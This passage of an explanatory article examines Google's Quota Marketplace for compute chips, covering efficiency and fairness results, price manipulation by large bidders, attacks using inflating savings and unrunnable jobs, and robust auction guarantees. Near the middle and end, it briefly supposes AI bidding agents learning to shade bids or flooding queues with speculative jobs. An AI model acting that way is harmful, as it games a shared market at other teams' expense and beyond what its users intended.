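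The argument depends on every team predicting its own future needs and all future prices, and spending its credits in the best way given those prices. It also requires that no team is large enough to affect a price and that total demand is at least as high as supply in every round. The model has a single type of chip, and each chip is worth the same to a team until its demand is met, so the model excludes jobs that need a complete set of linked chips.

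Pareto efficiency is also a weaker standard than maximum welfare. Suppose a chip is always worth 10 per round to one team and 1 to another, and two chips are available for two rounds. If the teams have equal credits, each gets half the chips, for a total value of 22. Giving the first team both chips in both rounds would raise the total to 40. The equal split is still Pareto efficient because the second team would lose from the change. The market cannot correct this, so administrators would have to give the first team more credits, which requires knowing that its work is more valuable.

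The fairness theorem gives a minimum for the share of chips a team receives over time. A team that pays on average f times the overall average price receives at least 1/f of the share its credits entitle it to, so a team that pays 25% more than average gets at least 80% of that share. The researchers observed that teams' long-run average prices varied less than prices did from day to day, but gave no figures. A team that mainly needs chips before the same conference deadlines as everyone else would pay more than average, so its guaranteed share would be smaller.

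Rules like Karma's can do much worse by this measure, because they have no way to account for a team's need ending soon. For example, three teams might share three chips over three rounds, with one team needing chips only in the first round. An equal split gives that team one chip instead of its fair share of three. In the market, it can spend all its credits at once and get three, provided the other teams expect lower prices later and wait.

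### A bidder large enough to move the price

Team A in the three-team example is not a price-taker. If it bids 60 credits instead of 100, the price falls from 2 to 1.50, and A gets 40 chips instead of 50. At the higher bid, the last ten chips cost it 40 credits, or 4 each, twice the posted price of 2. An agent that notices this has a reason to bid less and save the credits for another day. The ten chips then go to C, even if they are worth more to A.

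Sivan and colleagues do not analyse this case, but a small example shows how the efficiency result fails. Two teams share a pool for two rounds and start with one credit each. The whole pool is worth 2 to team 1 in the first round and 1 in the second, while for team 2 these values are reversed. If both teams ignored their effect on the price, each would spend its whole credit in the round it values more, get the whole pool in that round and gain 2.

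Agents that anticipate their effect on the price hold back in their better round, as they do under proportional sharing, and spend the rest of their credit in the other. In equilibrium, each team spends two thirds of its credit in its better round and one third in the other. Its value is

2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3

Each team is a sixth worse off than it could be, so the allocation is not Pareto efficient. The loss depends on how much urgency varies. If the less urgent round were worth a tenth as much as the more urgent one, each team would lose about 8%.

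A large bidder can also make prices harder for everyone else to predict. Suppose a small team saves 50 credits for a deadline, expecting a price of 1, and a large agent starts a batch of experiments that pushes the price to 2. The small team gets 25 chips instead of 50 and would have done better to spend some of its credits earlier. The efficiency proof no longer applies because the team's spending plan was not the best one for the actual prices. The fairness theorem still holds if the team spends all its credits, since it depends only on what teams pay, but its guarantee weakens as the team's average price rises.

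Google's own bidder probably limits the problem, because its published description includes no step for lowering bids to bring down the price. The risk would grow if a large team replaced it with a learning agent that could study months of price history. Google DeepMind already lets AI agents control part of its computing budget and run experiments for its next Gemini model, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). The lab has not disclosed how large that part is, and it is unclear whether the agents bid for chips in Quota Marketplace.

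Google also allocates some computing capacity by priority rather than price. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's most advanced research has first claim on capacity (EconoTimes, *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*, 2026). If this priority removes chips from the marketplace, the remaining teams face a price rise that they could not have foreseen from one another's bids.

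### Savings that grow in value

Google's rules forbid teams from deliberately disrupting each other. Sivan and colleagues report no actual attacks, but they describe two that could work among less cooperative users.

One strategy exploits the exchange rate between business units. For example, a unit with a weight of 60 creates 600 credits an hour, so each is worth 0.1 in the common currency, and one of its teams saves 1,000 of them. The unit then creates only 60 credits an hour, so each new credit is worth 1. If old credits also rise in value, the team's savings go from being worth 100 to 1,000 in the common currency, and the team gains purchasing power at the expense of every other unit.

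The system could prevent this by recording the exchange rate at which the unit created each credit, but a team would then hold credits of many different values and find it hard to know what it could buy. The system could instead shrink old balances whenever a unit's credits rise in value. That would be fair in principle, but engineers would lose savings because of a decision by the head of their unit. The researchers expect complaints and treat the problem as unsolved.

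Two existing safeguards slow the attack down. One is the cap on bids, which stops a team from spending its savings all at once. A team with an income of 50 credits an hour and a cap of three times income can bid at most 150 credits an hour, however much it has saved. In the attack, the team's income in credits falls to a tenth while each credit becomes ten times as valuable, so the cap stays the same in the common currency. The team cannot bid more than before, but it can keep bidding at the maximum for much longer.

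The other safeguard is an affordability rule. A team may bid only what it could keep paying for the next 120 minutes, so a team with 200 credits and no new income can bid at most 100 credits an hour. The rule is mainly meant to keep bids from jumping whenever the system pays out income or collects charges. It also prevents short bursts of very high bids.

Both limits also disadvantage honest teams. A team may have saved credits for months for one exceptionally urgent job, and a cap stops it from showing how urgent the job is. A looser cap would let it do so, but would also let any team with large savings flood the market with credits.

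### Jobs that never run

The other attack relies on Google charging only for jobs that run. A team submits a job that is almost impossible to place, such as one that needs every chip of a certain type at one location, and sets it to fail immediately if it starts. The automated bidder bids for the job, the price rises, and the team pays nothing.

In the three-team example, a fourth team could bid 80 credits for such a job. The price would rise from 2 to 3. A would get 33 chips instead of 50, and C would get 20 instead of 30. B would still get 20 but pay 60 credits for them instead of 40. The market would assign the other 27 chips to a job that never runs, so they might stand idle or go to jobs without priority. The other teams would also use up their credits faster than they should. Neither safeguard would stop this, because the fourth team could afford its bid and would never have to spend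 the credits.

A bidding agent could unintentionally do the same damage if it learns to keep many speculative jobs in the queue, as some blockchain bots do with transactions.

Charging teams for the chips they reserve would make the attacker pay its 80 credits. But honest teams would also pay for chips they could not use whenever the scheduler failed to find the right location or shape. At the rates Google reports, these failures would be common enough to matter. Google has recently moved part of the scheduling into the marketplace, which should make them less common and the charge easier to justify.

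Google already charges outside customers this way for some reservations. According to Google Cloud's *Capacity overview*, a customer that books capacity in advance for less than 90 days pays for the whole period, whether or not it uses the machines. But that customer knows beforehand which capacity it has reserved, while a team in the marketplace may win chips that turn out to be in the wrong place.

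VCG payments are another possible remedy, since they charge each job for the value other jobs lose because of it. A small job that displaces nothing would be nearly free, and a job that cannot run would not raise prices for the jobs that can. But every job would have its own price, and Google preferred one published price per type of chip, which engineers can look up before deciding where and when to run a job.

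### Protection when other agents misbehave

The theorems for Quota Marketplace assume that every team behaves sensibly. Separate research covers what a single agent can secure if the others are irrational, hostile or working together. The usual model has one item per round, such as an hour on a shared cluster. Each agent starts with credits in proportion to its fair share, and most versions use a first-price auction.

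*Online Resource Sharing* (Lin, Hall and colleagues, 2025) measures the result against an agent's ideal utility, the value the agent would get from its fair share of the rounds if it could choose the best ones. Suppose a laboratory has a quarter share of a cluster for 1,000 hours, and an hour is worth 10 to it a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. It would ideally take its 250 hours when they are worth 10 each, so its ideal utility is 250 × 10 = 2,500.

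Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer first showed that an agent can secure about half its ideal utility, whatever the others do, by bidding the same amount in every valuable hour. The laboratory would get about 1,250 even if every other laboratory tried to block it, because a rival must outbid it and give up the credits the rival bid. However, a fixed bid lets rivals know exactly how much they need to beat. Lin, Hall and colleagues showed that an agent can raise its guarantee to 59% by drawing its bid at random from a suitable range. They also proved that no strategy that always draws from the same range can guarantee more than 60%.

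A different payment rule does slightly better. In Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, agents name no price and only request the item or stay out. The system picks a winner at random among those who request it. If k agents made a request, the winner pays

8/3 × k / (k + 1) credits

An agent with no rivals pays 1.33 credits, and one that wins against two rivals pays 2. An agent that makes requests only in its best rounds, up to its fair share, secures 62.5% of its ideal utility. This rule is also much simpler for an agent, which only has to recognise its best rounds and does not have to choose a bid.

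No rule can guarantee every agent more than about 63%. If many agents each want the item in their fair share of rounds, chosen at random, nobody wants it in about 37% of rounds, and several agents want it at once in many others.

A strategy that protects an agent against hostile rivals is not always the best one against ordinary rivals. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) notes that Karma's rule with α at zero has no equilibrium in which each agent's request depends only on what the current round is worth to it. With slightly higher payments, this request-only rule does have such an equilibrium, at least approximately. Agents then get about 63% of their ideal utility, and still get 61% if the others misbehave.

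Csóka returned to the first-price auction with credits and let agents adjust their bids to their remaining budget and the number of rounds left. With n equal budgets, an agent can secure

1/n × the expected highest of n values drawn from its own range

per round, apart from a loss that becomes negligible over a long series. If there are four agents and an item is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to this agent, the guarantee is 1/4 × 4/5 = 0.20 per round. Taking turns would give it 0.125. For the laboratory in the earlier example, the formula gives 68% of its ideal utility, compared with 59% from random bids that ignore the remaining budget. Csóka also proved that no other allocation could make every agent more than 28.3% better off than it is in equilibrium.

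A lottery could help with jobs that need a complete block of chips. In *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026), each buyer divides its credits among several items and wins each one with a probability equal to its share of the credits bid on it. If each item were a block of 64 linked chips, a team would get all 64 or none, whereas Quota Marketplace might give it 50. The paper's guarantee holds at every equilibrium of a single sale but does not protect an agent whose rivals behave irrationally.

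None of these guarantees applies directly to Quota Marketplace, where teams receive a steady income of credits and buy many chips at a shared price. The repeated-auction results also assume that an agent's values are independent from round to round and unrelated to other agents' values. Training jobs often don't fit these assumptions, because a job that is urgent this hour is usually urgent the next, and shared deadlines make several teams' jobs urgent at the same time.
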